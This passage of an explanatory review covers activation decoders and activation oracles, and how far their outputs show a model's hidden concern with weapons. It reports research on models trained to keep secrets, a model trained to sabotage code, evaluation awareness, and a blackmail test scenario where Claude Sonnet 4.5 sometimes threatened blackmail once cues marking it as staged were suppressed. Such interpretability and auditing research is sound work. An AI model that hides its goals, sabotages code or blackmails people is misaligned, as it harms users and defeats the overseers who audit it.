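# Activation decoders and what they can say about a model's concern with weapons and other sensitive topics

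## What an activation decoder is, and what "thinking about weapons" could mean

An activation decoder is a language model trained to turn the internal state of another language model, called the target model, into text. This internal state consists of long lists of numbers, called activations, that the target model computes while processing a prompt. The decoder takes one or more of these lists and describes them or answers a question about them. Researchers want such descriptions because a model's written answer leaves out most of what the model computed to produce it. For example, a correct and polite answer to a chemistry question doesn't reveal whether the model classed the question as a possible request about weapons.

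Suppose a decoder, given an activation from that exchange, outputs a sentence about chemical weapons. The sentence may be false. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes one kind of decoder in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) and warns that the decoder's explanations are sometimes wrong. Even a true sentence may mislead, because "thinking about weapons" covers everything from having just processed the word to planning an attack.

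### Tokens, layers and activations

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("edly" can be a token). For each token the model keeps a vector, that is, a list of numbers of fixed length, and it updates this vector in a series of steps called layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms what is already there. Both parts add their result to the vector instead of overwriting it. If h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, then, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out,

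h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output.

The running total is the residual stream. An activation is the value of that total at one layer and one token.

The contents of an activation vector change with depth. At the first layer, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. At the last layer, multiplying the vector by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, gives a score for every possible next token. The middle layers hold what the model computes in between, and decoders mostly read there. Because of attention, the activation at a word like "the" can carry information about a word thirty tokens back, or about the subject of the whole conversation. So weapons-related information at a harmless token is not strange in itself.

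The simplest tool for finding such information is a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation as input. To build one for weapons, a researcher collects activations from texts that are about weapons and texts that are not, labels them, and fits a formula that separates the two groups. A probe is usually linear, which means it multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Probes take little compute, but each detects only the property its builder chose in advance. A weapons probe would not show whether the model also represents the possibility that it is being tested. Decoders could avoid this limitation because they output free text.

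### From vocabulary words to a model that reads activations

The earliest step towards free text was the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist published in 2020. It applies the unembedding matrix, normally used at the end of the model, to an activation from the middle. The result is a ranked list of the tokens the model would rank as most likely if its computation stopped there. Barez and colleagues note that the matrix is designed for vectors in the last layer's format, and a middle layer may organise its information quite differently. The output is also only a list of tokens, so "gas", "treaty" and "ban" near the top would suggest a topic but not show how the three are related.

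Two methods from 2024, SelfIE (Chen and colleagues) and Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues), use the language model itself to translate its activations into words. Both run the target model on a text, save an activation, and then run the same model on a different prompt, replacing one or more of its internal vectors with the saved one (researchers call this patching). One Patchscopes prompt reads "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". The pattern leads the model to repeat the last item, which has been replaced internally with the saved activation. According to Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), SelfIE patches the activation into blank positions before a phrase such as "Sure, I'll summarize your message", and the model then writes the summary.

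Neither method involves any training, which makes them attractive but also causes problems. An ordinary model has never had to process a vector from its own middle layers in the place where the researcher inserts it, and Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) call the results "often brittle" in *LatentQA*. They instead finetuned a copy of the target model on activations paired with questions and answers. In their example, the target model is told to be a pirate and asked about the colour of the sky. The decoder receives activations from that question, plus a question of its own about the model's goal, and learns to produce "To sail the Seven Seas". Pan and colleagues took activations from layer 15 of the target, where they expected the richest meaning, and inserted them at layer 0 of the decoder, which left all of the decoder's layers available to process them.

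A later version by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, is the easiest to follow step by step. An activation oracle is a decoder that answers whatever question the user puts to it about an activation. The user writes a prompt with the number of the layer the activations come from, one placeholder token for each activation (a plain question mark will do), and then the question in ordinary English, for example whether a film review is positive. The oracle begins to process this prompt like any other. After its second layer, the software changes the vector h at each placeholder by adding the saved activation v, rescaled to the length of h:

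h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. The remaining layers then run as normal, and the oracle writes its answer. The rescaling lets one oracle accept vectors of very different sizes, but it preserves only the direction of v, so the oracle cannot use the length of v as a clue to how strongly the target model represented something. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders don't use a question. They pair a model that describes the activation with one that rebuilds the activation from the description.

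All of these decoders started out as language models, with a language model's fluency and knowledge of the world. A decoder can therefore produce a well-formed sentence about weapons with or without support from the vector.

### Four harmless prompts

Four prompts serve to keep the possible meanings apart. None of them asks for anything dangerous.

- (A) The user asks about the history of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons.
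- (B) The user asks how to store pesticide safely at home. The prompt does not mention weapons.
- (C) The user tells the model to keep weapons in mind while copying out the sentence "The bakery on the corner opens at seven."
- (D) The user tells the model to copy out the same sentence, and nothing else.

If the model follows its instructions, C and D result in exactly the same output tokens, so neither a person nor a monitor could tell them apart from the outputs alone. Whether the internal states differ is an empirical question, and there is good evidence from other topics that they do.

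Lindsey told Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking, or while not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". He then measured how closely the activations on the sentence's tokens aligned with a direction associated with that word. In every model he tested, the word's representation was stronger when the model was told to think about it than when it was told not to. In most models, it stayed above the baseline even when they were told not to think about the word. In Claude Opus 4.1, the representation fell to the baseline by the final layer, so it had effectively no influence on the output.

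*Verbalizable Representations* describes a similar test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 using the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. It ranks vocabulary tokens by how strongly an activation tends, on average over many contexts, to make the model produce them now or later. In one trial, the model was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", "orange" ranked first across a range of layers, then gave way in the last layers to the next piece of the word. Over many such trials, the target concept almost never appeared when the prompt didn't tell the model to concentrate on it.

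Neither of these examples involved weapons. C and D would probably differ in the same way, but a model with safety training may well treat an instruction about weapons differently from one about fruit, and the published results don't show whether it does. A difference between C and D could also come from the mere mention of weapons, since only C contains the word. *Verbalizable Representations* reports that a bare mention can bring a concept up almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. Attributing the difference to the instruction would require another version that mentions weapons in passing and then asks for the copy.

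What a decoder finds also depends on which token and layer it reads. Lindsey found the trace of the word to be "spiky", strong on some tokens and weak on others with no obvious pattern, and the difference between "think" and "don't think" usually appeared only in the second half of the model. Karvonen and colleagues ran their evaluations on activations from the halfway layer. They worked with other models, so the depths may not correspond, but a decoder that reads one token from one layer of C could easily miss what is there.

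### Four claims in one sentence

"The model is thinking about weapons" can be a claim about the text, the activation, the computation that leads to the model's answer, or what the model is trying to achieve. The table gives the answers one would expect for each prompt before measuring anything.

| Prompt | The text mentions weapons | The activation carries information about weapons | The model uses that information in its answer | The model aims at something involving weapons |
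|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: treaty history | Yes | Almost certainly | Almost certainly | No reason to think so |
| B: pesticide storage | No | Possibly | Possibly, in judging the hazard | No reason to think so |
| C: copying with weapons in mind | In the instruction, not in the copy | Probably | Not for the copied words | Only in that it follows an instruction about a topic |
| D: copying | No | Probably not | No | No |

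Anyone can check whether the text mentions weapons by reading it. Readers are most likely to read too much into a decoder's output when it shows only this. If a decoder outputs "chemical weapons" for an activation from A, a person who had read the prompt could have written the same thing.

To show that the activation carries information about weapons, a researcher has to recover it from activations the method has not seen and rule out simpler explanations. A probe trained to distinguish weapons texts from recipes may have learned to detect danger in general, or the style of news reports, and would then fire on B for the wrong reason. The training set should therefore include harmless texts about toxic substances. Barez and colleagues also describe a control in which the researcher trains a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracts its accuracy from that of the real probe. If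 the difference is small, the real probe's accuracy may reflect what the classifier can memorise and is weak evidence about the activation.

This claim becomes interesting with B because a model can represent an assessment that appears nowhere in its prompt. In one case from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a user mentioned taking a dangerous dose of medication, apparently unaware of the danger, and the Jacobian lens showed "WARNING" and "dangerous" while the model was still processing the message. A model might represent a link between pesticides and chemical weapons in the same way. But it might represent only "poison" and "children", in which case a decoder that outputs "weapons" for B would be wrong.

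A model can hold information without using it, so evidence of use has to come from changing the information inside the model and seeing whether the answer changes. Anthropic gave Claude a prompt asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" occurs in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it partway through the computation. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Researchers can also remove information: if w is the direction a probe has learned for weapons, subtracting the part of an activation that lies along w removes what the probe detected. If the answers to A then got worse, that would be evidence that the model had relied on it. Barez and colleagues add that finding no decline proves much less, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

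Whether a model uses a pattern also depends on the task. Anthropic's researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The same probably holds for C. Deleting the weapons pattern should leave the copied sentence unchanged, but might well change the model's reply if the user then asked what it had been keeping in mind.

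People worry about the claim about aims, but a topic word is poor evidence for it. In a test scenario that Anthropic describes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. "Leverage" and "blackmail" appeared in the lens as the model processed the emails about the affair. The unmodified model never attempted blackmail in this scenario, so reading those words as a plan would have been a mistake. It would perhaps not have been a completely baseless one, because the model sometimes threatened blackmail when the researchers suppressed the patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", which marked the scenario as staged.

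Better evidence of an aim comes from a model that Anthropic's researchers trained in a way that led it to write sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed "fraud", "secretly" and "deliberately" at the start of the model's response, but no such words in an unmodified model. The researchers already knew about the sabotage, nothing in the requests called for those words, and the unmodified model provided a comparison. A claim that a model has an aim involving weapons would need at least that much evidence, including weapons content on prompts like D, where nothing calls for it, and interventions showing that this content changes what the model chooses to do. On A, the text can mention weapons, the activation can encode them and the answer can depend on them even though the model is only explaining a treaty.

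## The view that a trained decoder can answer questions about hidden content

Pan et al. and Karvonen et al. take the most optimistic view of decoders. They think a language model can learn to read activations much as it can learn to read images, and can then answer questions about them that it wasn't trained on. If they are right, a researcher who wants to know whether a model has linked a pesticide question to weapons can ask the decoder instead of collecting labelled texts and fitting a probe.

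The best evidence for this view comes from tests on hidden content. Researchers train a decoder on material where they know the right answers, then ask it about something that the target model never writes and that nobody could work out from the prompt. If the decoder answers correctly more often than earlier tools do, it is probably using the activations and has probably learned something more general than its training questions. This evidence is more convincing the more the test differs from the training.

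### How to label an activation

Nobody has a collection of activations paired with correct descriptions, and a person can't write a description by looking at the numbers. Pan and colleagues instead give the target model an instruction and treat that instruction as a description of the internal state it produces. They call the instruction the control and the text that follows it the stimulus. In the pirate example, "be a pirate" is the control and the question about the colour of the sky is the stimulus. Without a control, the model would answer most prompts in its default style, so there would be little to ask the decoder about.

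OpenAI's o1-preview model wrote the training material by producing several thousand controls, expanding each into a dialogue, and then writing questions and answers about the dialogue. Some questions ask for the control itself, and others ask what follows from it (such as the pirate being "brash and fearless"). The dataset has 16,732 items: 4,670 about goals, 3,359 about personas, and 8,703 about information supplied by the control.

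The activations at the words "be a pirate" still encode those words almost literally, so a decoder that always received activations from the whole prompt could learn to copy the words. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues sometimes withhold the control's activations and supply only those from the stimulus, which still contain information about the control because attention carries it forward. Other training examples use the control alone, or the stimulus together with the target's response.

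Training adjusts the decoder so that, given activations v and a question q, it finds the written answer more probable. For an answer made up of the tokens a₁ to aₙ, training minimises

loss = −Σ log p(aᵢ | v, q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the decoder assigns to each token of the answer.

Prompt C would fit this scheme well. The instruction to keep weapons in mind would be the control, and the decoder would receive activations only from the bakery sentence and learn to answer "weapons" when asked what the model has in mind. But the label would be "weapons" even if the target model had ignored the instruction. Pan and colleagues call their dataset "pseudo-labeled". They found that target models did not always follow a simply worded control, so they made the wording more emphatic or had a more capable model write the conversation. Either step makes the labels more accurate on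 average, but each label still records only the instruction, and nobody has checked it against the activation.

### What LatentQA recovered

To test the decoder on hidden instructions, Pan and colleagues told a target model to pretend to be a famous person or fictional character, then gave it five ordinary requests. The instruction was in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before a conversation and users normally don't see. The decoder received only the activations from the user's messages, while GPT-4 had to guess the persona from the whole visible dialogue, including the target's replies. None of the personas had appeared in the decoder's training.

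The decoder beat GPT-4 by 2.7 percentage points on a mixed list of 25 personas and by 18.7 points on a harder list of 25 scientists. It beat SelfIE, which involves no training, by more than 75 points on both lists. In one example, the target played Claude Shannon and hinted at work on codes. The dialogue fit Alan Turing equally well, but the decoder's answers pointed to Shannon.

GPT-4 was at a disadvantage here because the target model had read the name "Claude Shannon" and GPT-4 had not. The decoder could recover an earlier instruction from later activations, which is useful for a case like C, but it did not have to find anything that was missing from the target's input.

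A test on factual relations comes closer to that. The decoder receives activations from a phrase such as "the World Cup winner Italy" and has to name the country's currency, which the phrase does not mention. Pan and colleagues report an average gain of 32.2 points over linear probes and 38.2 points over earlier decoding methods. However, the decoder is a copy of the target model, so it could have recovered only "Italy" from the activations and supplied "euro" from what it learned in training.

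There is also some doubt about how well the released system works. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from the published code and trained decoder. Barez and colleagues list the generality of the learned mapping among the method's open problems. Karvonen and colleagues reused the dataset but trained their own decoders, so their results don't depend on the released one.

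Pan and colleagues also used their decoder to steer target models, reducing stereotyping and producing behaviours that were not in the decoder's training data. They report that this steering can bring out harmful knowledge in safety-trained models, so a decoder for sensitive topics needs careful handling.

### From one dataset to a million examples

Karvonen and colleagues kept the basic method but made the training much broader. They trained their activation oracles on about a million examples of three kinds.

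| Training task | Examples | A typical question | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting nearby words | 600,000 | Which tokens come before (or after) this? | The text itself |
| Yes/no classification | 336,000 | Does this text mention London? | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| Questions about a system prompt | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | The dataset of Pan and colleagues |

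The word-prediction task needs no labels, so researchers can make as much training data for it as they like. They take a passage from a web page or a chatbot conversation, save the activations at one or more tokens, and train the oracle to write the tokens before or after them. The target tokens never overlap with the ones that supplied the activations, so an oracle that only learned to name the token at each position would fail.

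The classification questions cover whether a statement is true, whether a review is positive, what tense a sentence is in, and similar properties. In two thirds of these examples the oracle receives a single activation, taken from one to five tokens before the end of the text. Karvonen and colleagues chose this proportion because an oracle given activations from the whole text could solve many of the tasks by reconstructing the text and answering from that. They varied the position because always reading the same token led to brittle results.

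During training, the oracles receive activations from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the target model. They also classified texts well using layers a third and two thirds of the way through, which were not used in training, but did much worse with layers near the start. For secret-keeping models, whose activations differ more from the training data, the halfway layer gave better results than the three-quarter layer. The choice of layer therefore probably matters when an auditor is looking for an unfamiliar kind of content.

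Karvonen and colleagues at first inserted each activation by replacing the oracle's own vector, as Pan and colleagues did. During training, the oracle's own vectors at the placeholder tokens grew about 20-fold when activations were inserted after the first layer, and about 100,000-fold when they were inserted after the second. Karvonen and colleagues solved the problem by rescaling the activation and adding it to the oracle's vector.

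For the three open models in the study, the finetuning used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the target model's weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, took about ten hours on one H100 graphics processor, so a university group could afford it. A fourth oracle, for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, had all its weights finetuned and read only one middle layer.

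The oracle is trained only on activations from the original target model. It is then tested on a finetuned version of that model, which has knowledge or behaviors that were not part of the oracle's training.

### The secret word

*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) introduced a test based on the party game Taboo. The test uses 20 models, each finetuned to give hints about a different secret word without saying it. The words are common single-token English nouns, such as "moon" or "gold". In the training conversations, the assistant gives hints and the user guesses wrongly or asks for another hint. The secret word appears nowhere in the training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints. It must also refuse to confirm the word when a user guesses correctly.

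Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, turned this into a benchmark with two other kinds of secret. In their first version, a model finetuned only on hints about gold developed activation patterns biased towards gold. This made the word unrealistically easy to read, so they mixed ten times as much unrelated chat into the training data. They then tested several tools, including the logit lens, by passing each tool's output to a small language model that had to guess the secret.

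Karvonen and colleagues took activations from a Taboo model as it processed the prompt "This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?" The model answers this prompt without revealing the word. They asked the oracle, "What is the secret word in this text?" It named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads the model's internals.

The result is impressive even though the oracle was wrong about four times out of five. The word was in neither the prompt nor the output, and the oracle had to produce it rather than choose it from a list. The oracle's training had not included secret words or finetuned models.

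The comparison with 4% is inexact. Karvonen and colleagues took that figure from Cywiński and colleagues, who report averages over three secret words, but Karvonen and colleagues describe the benchmark as having 20. The earlier experiments also used a model with four billion parameters, less than half the size of the oracle, to make the final guess, so a weaker guesser may account for some of the gap.

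It is also unclear what a perfect oracle would score. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a Taboo model can refuse a direct demand for its secret word without representing the word in its activations, and they think the word is present in only a fraction of such exchanges. Some of the oracle's errors may therefore be guesses about activations that did not contain the answer. The oracle's score also depends on which activations it is given. It did better with a single activation, from the token that opens the assistant's turn, than with activations from the whole prompt. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor without the right answers would have trouble finding the best token.

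### Other secrets and misaligned models

The benchmark includes models that have learned the user's gender but deny knowing it. Cywiński and colleagues trained each model on questions whose best answer depends on the user's gender, with the answers written either all for a woman or all for a man. The oracle read the activations from a prompt asking what gender the model had on file, and had to answer "Male" or "Female". It was right 97% of the time, and 99.5% when it read only the last ten tokens.

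Guessing would be right 50% of the time here, because the question names the property and offers two values. This makes the task much easier than finding an unknown word, and a yes/no question about weapons would be easier for the same reason. Offering the options can also bias the answer. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle trained by the original recipe whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. To offset a possible preference for the option mentioned last, the study asked the question with the options in both orders and compared the scores the oracle gave to the two words.

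In the remaining secret-keeping task, the target model receives an instruction in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model follows the instruction but does not reveal it. The oracle scored 59%, and the best earlier tool that reads internals scored 52%. Cywiński and colleagues did better without looking inside the model. They wrote the opening of its reply, something like "My secret is:", and let the model continue, which revealed the instruction more than 90% of the time.

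The test on misaligned models used six that had been finetuned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. Half of the finetuning data was ordinary chat. Karvonen and colleagues gave each finetuned model and its original the same harmless request, for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and subtracted one model's activations from the other's. The oracle described the difference, though it had never been trained on such differences. An auditing agent based on GPT-5 received ten of these descriptions and had to work out what the finetuning had been about.

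The agent averaged 2 out of 5, about the same as with a specialised tool that needs tuning for each task. A score of 2 means it identified the subject, such as medicine or finance. Higher scores required noticing that something was wrong with the model. Only one of the six finetunes showed much misaligned behaviour outside its own subject, so there may have been little more to find. Still, the experiment is evidence that an oracle can help identify a finetune's topic from an unrelated prompt, but not that it can recognise bad intentions. In a lay summary for the ICML 2026 conference, Karvonen and colleagues give the example of asking for the hidden goal of a model secretly trained to manipulate users, but none of their four auditing tasks involved such a model.

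They also tested knowledge about 100 invented people. Each person had a favourite food, a favourite sport and other attributes, shuffled so that nobody could guess them from the name. The researchers finetuned the target model on texts about these people, then gave it only "My name is" and a name, and the oracle had to supply an attribute. Oracle accuracy for the open models rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training mix, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. When asked directly, the finetuned open models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly. On the original version of this test, decoders trained only with the LatentQA method were barely better than chance.

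### Whether more data helps

If oracles are learning a general skill, more varied training should improve their performance on tasks outside the training data. Karvonen and colleagues compared an untrained model with oracles trained on the system-prompt questions alone, on those plus the classification tasks, and on all three kinds of data. The full mix gave the best result in ten of the twelve combinations of model and test, and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two.

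The full mix is also larger, so size alone might explain the improvement. To check this, the researchers trained two oracles for Qwen3-8B on 400,000 examples each. One received only system-prompt and classification questions. For the other, 60% of the examples involved predicting nearby words, which left far fewer that resembled the test questions, but it still did better on most tests. An oracle trained on the full million examples did better still.

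This is probably the best argument for the optimistic view, because it suggests that today's error rates are not fixed by the method. However, the size of the benefit varied. In the secret-keeping tests on Google's Gemma model, training on the system-prompt questions alone brought the oracle close to the best earlier tools, but on Qwen3-8B an oracle trained only on those questions did poorly and needed the other data.

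### From a secret word to an unspoken weapons topic

Of these tests, Taboo is the most similar to naming a weapons topic that a model never mentions. Suppose the target model connects the pesticide in prompt B with chemical weapons and then gives ordinary storage advice. The word "weapons" appears in neither the question nor the answer, just as "moon" appears in neither the demand nor the refusal. A decoder that only repeated the visible text would fail in both cases. The Taboo result shows that a decoder can sometimes succeed, at least with a common noun in a nine-billion-parameter model.

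The analogy fails because the hidden content comes from a different source in each case. A Taboo model was trained on hundreds of conversations in which every good answer depended on one word. A passing association between pesticides and weapons would not have been trained in this way, and may be much fainter. Cywiński and colleagues warn that secrets which arise more naturally, over several stages of training, may be spread more widely through the model's representations and be harder to extract. The flaw in their first Taboo models shows how much the training method can matter.

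The question "What is the secret word in this text?" also assumes that there is a secret word, and every Taboo model has one. The 21% therefore measures how often the oracle finds a secret that exists. It doesn't measure how often the oracle would invent one, which may matter more for weapons because nearly all the conversations an auditor might check would have no hidden weapons content. If an auditor asked which weapon the model was thinking about on prompt D, the question would likewise push the oracle to name something, and the Taboo score doesn't show how often it would decline to.

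Scoring would be harder too. The answer to a Taboo question is one noun, so a guess either matches it or doesn't. But if a decoder outputs "dangerous chemicals" for prompt B, someone has to decide whether that counts as a reference to weapons.

### The authors' own reservations

Karvonen and colleagues say that their oracles often guess wrongly and answer even when their confidence is low, because nothing in the training teaches them to express uncertainty. The loss function encourages guessing, since an oracle can reduce its loss even when an activation contains no useful information by giving more probability to answers that are common in the training data. Its probabilities may then be spread over many words, but the sentence it writes includes only one of them. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) suspect that the LatentQA questions make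 this worse by rewarding guesses. They propose better training data and find that asking the same question repeatedly helps filter out bad answers on Taboo.

An oracle's answer also doesn't show which part of the activation led to it, how the target model computed that part, or whether the target went on to use it. Karvonen and colleagues describe the method as a kind of black-box interpretability, in which one network that nobody fully understands is used to report on another. They add that simpler methods are often enough. In an informal trial, an oracle flagged two of the three false details in a model's description of a film, but asking the model follow-up questions about what it had said worked about as well.

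In its own account of the work, Anthropic warns that an oracle may be "too expressive", a problem that would remain even if the oracle stopped guessing. A target model might represent several clues about a user without inferring that the user is Irish, and an oracle trained to predict nationality could combine the clues itself. The oracle's answer would then be correct about the user but wrong about what the target model had inferred. With prompt B, the target may represent only a toxic product, a household and a request for safe storage. An oracle asked about weapons could make the connection itself, because it has learned, like any language model, that some toxic chemicals have military uses.

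## The view that reconstruction keeps a description tied to the activation

In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one model describes an activation without being asked a leading question, and a second model has to rebuild the activation from that description alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues argue that training a pair of models on this task makes the descriptions more informative about what the target model represents. If they are right, an unprompted mention of weapons in an NLA's description deserves more trust than an oracle's answer to a question about weapons.

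The method also avoids the labelling problem that Pan and colleagues faced, because training compares the rebuilt activation with the original and doesn't need a correct description. Slava Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method and called it a cycle-consistent activation oracle. Cycle consistency means that a round trip, here from activation to text and back, should end close to where it started.

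### The round trip

The first half of an NLA, the verbalizer V, takes an activation h and writes a description z. The second half, the reconstructor R, takes z and produces a guess R(z) at the original activation. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖², with z sampled from V(h)

E stands for the average over activations from a large collection of texts and over the descriptions the verbalizer might write for each. Since the raw value of L is hard to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

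FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. If always guessing h̄ gave an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error were 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The FVE measures how accurately the vectors are rebuilt, so an FVE of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the sentences are true. The researchers rescale every activation to length 1, so an NLA, like an activation oracle, receives only the vector's direction.

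The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer's prompt is a fixed instruction to write four or five short snippets describing a vector, with the activation in place of one token. The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one under study. It takes the description as input, and a learned formula converts its activation at the last token into a guess at the original activation.

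### The warm start and the words "thinking about"

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a warm start. They cut off texts at random points, save the target's activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize each shortened text. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After this stage the FVE is typically about 0.3 to 0.4.

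The prompt for these summaries matters a great deal for any claim about what a model is thinking. It asked Opus 4.5 for the most important features a language model would use to predict how a text continues, with a focus on what the model must be "thinking about" where the text ends. Opus 4.5 saw only the text, not the activation, so its summaries are sensible guesses about what a language model would need. For example, given a passage on Korean history that broke off in the middle of the word "Joseon", it wrote that the dynasty's name had to be completed and that the style was that of a formal chronicle.

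Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "leads the witness". They wanted the verbalizer to start close to its eventual task, and they accept that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. They tried to limit these biases by using mostly ordinary text instead of chatbot conversations, where Opus 4.5 might have guessed at an assistant's private thoughts.

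So the verbalizer learned from Opus 4.5's guesses to write as if it were reporting a model's thoughts. Suppose an NLA reads an activation from prompt A, the question about treaty history, and writes that the model is thinking about chemical weapons. With a different warm-start prompt, it might have described the same activation as "text about a chemical weapons treaty, date expected next", so the word "thinking" adds no evidence about what the model was thinking.

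### Training by reconstruction

After the warm start, the summaries are no longer needed. The verbalizer writes descriptions of new activations and learns by reinforcement, so training makes a description more likely when it leads to a smaller reconstruction error and thus a higher reward. For the open models in the study, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, so training can favour the ones that led to better reconstructions. The reconstructor then takes one step of ordinary regression on the same batch, learning to predict the true activations from the descriptions. Each half therefore adapts to the other, although within a single step the verbalizer's reward treats the reconstructor as fixed.

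If reconstruction were the only goal, the verbalizer could drift into language that only the reconstructor understands. To discourage this, the researchers add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, it compares the verbalizer's probabilities for each next token with the ones it had after the warm start. Leaving aside a logarithm that the researchers apply to the error, the verbalizer learns to maximise

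−‖h − R(z)‖² − β · KL(V ‖ V₀)

where V₀ is the verbalizer after the warm start and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty helps to keep the descriptions in readable English, but it also favours whatever other habits the verbalizer picked up from Opus 4.5.

This stage raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8, with each doubling of the number of training steps adding roughly the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, 1.5 days of training on 16 H100 processors raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Anthropic has released the training code and trained NLAs for this model and Llama-3.3-70B, which has allowed outsiders to test the method.

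Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran five tests of whether the descriptions convey facts that the researchers could establish independently, such as a user's occupation. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only slightly. For Opus 4.6, accuracy on classification questions rose from 83% to 86%. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests. This comparison is rough because the target models differ, but it is a reason not to rank NLAs by FVE alone.

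In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev reports that his descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. He took this mainly as a sign that the round trip worked, not that the descriptions were good. Text can reliably identify an activation without describing it.

More training doesn't always help either. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B and tracked several tests over 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. Scores on every test improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, and recovery of secret words in the Taboo test mostly did too, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying the methods behind the model's silent arithmetic and the period a book was written in. They suggest that an NLA may drop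 information an auditor wants if other information is more useful for rebuilding the vector. A faint link between pesticide and weapons in prompt B could be lost this way.

### Why an unprompted mention counts for more

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give unprompted mentions more weight than answers to direct questions. If someone asks an activation oracle whether the target model represents the user as a Russian speaker, the oracle can produce a plausible answer from the question alone. An NLA receives no question, so when its description mentions Russian, the word is more likely to come from the activation.

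A good example comes from early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions mentioned the coming language well before the switch and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

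The near-zero rate for other languages is important here. An unprompted mention is strong evidence only if the verbalizer rarely mentions the topic when the activation doesn't contain it. In terms of probabilities, what counts is the ratio

P(mention | topic in the activation) / P(mention | topic not in the activation)

A leading question raises the lower probability, because the decoder becomes more likely to mention the topic either way. Without a question, that probability is probably smaller but not zero. Like an oracle, a verbalizer could use its own knowledge to link the pesticide in prompt B to weapons. To judge such a mention, an auditor would need to know how often the same NLA mentions weapons when it decodes activations from harmless text about bleach or rat poison.

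### Unspoken suspicion of being tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is in a test, is the best-tested case of NLA descriptions containing something the model did not say. Developers care about it because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than elsewhere. In a blackmail scenario like the one Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 made no threat and did not mention any suspicion, but one NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

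Because nobody can check such a sentence against the model's actual belief, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should raise or lower the suspicion and tested whether the NLA's descriptions changed accordingly.

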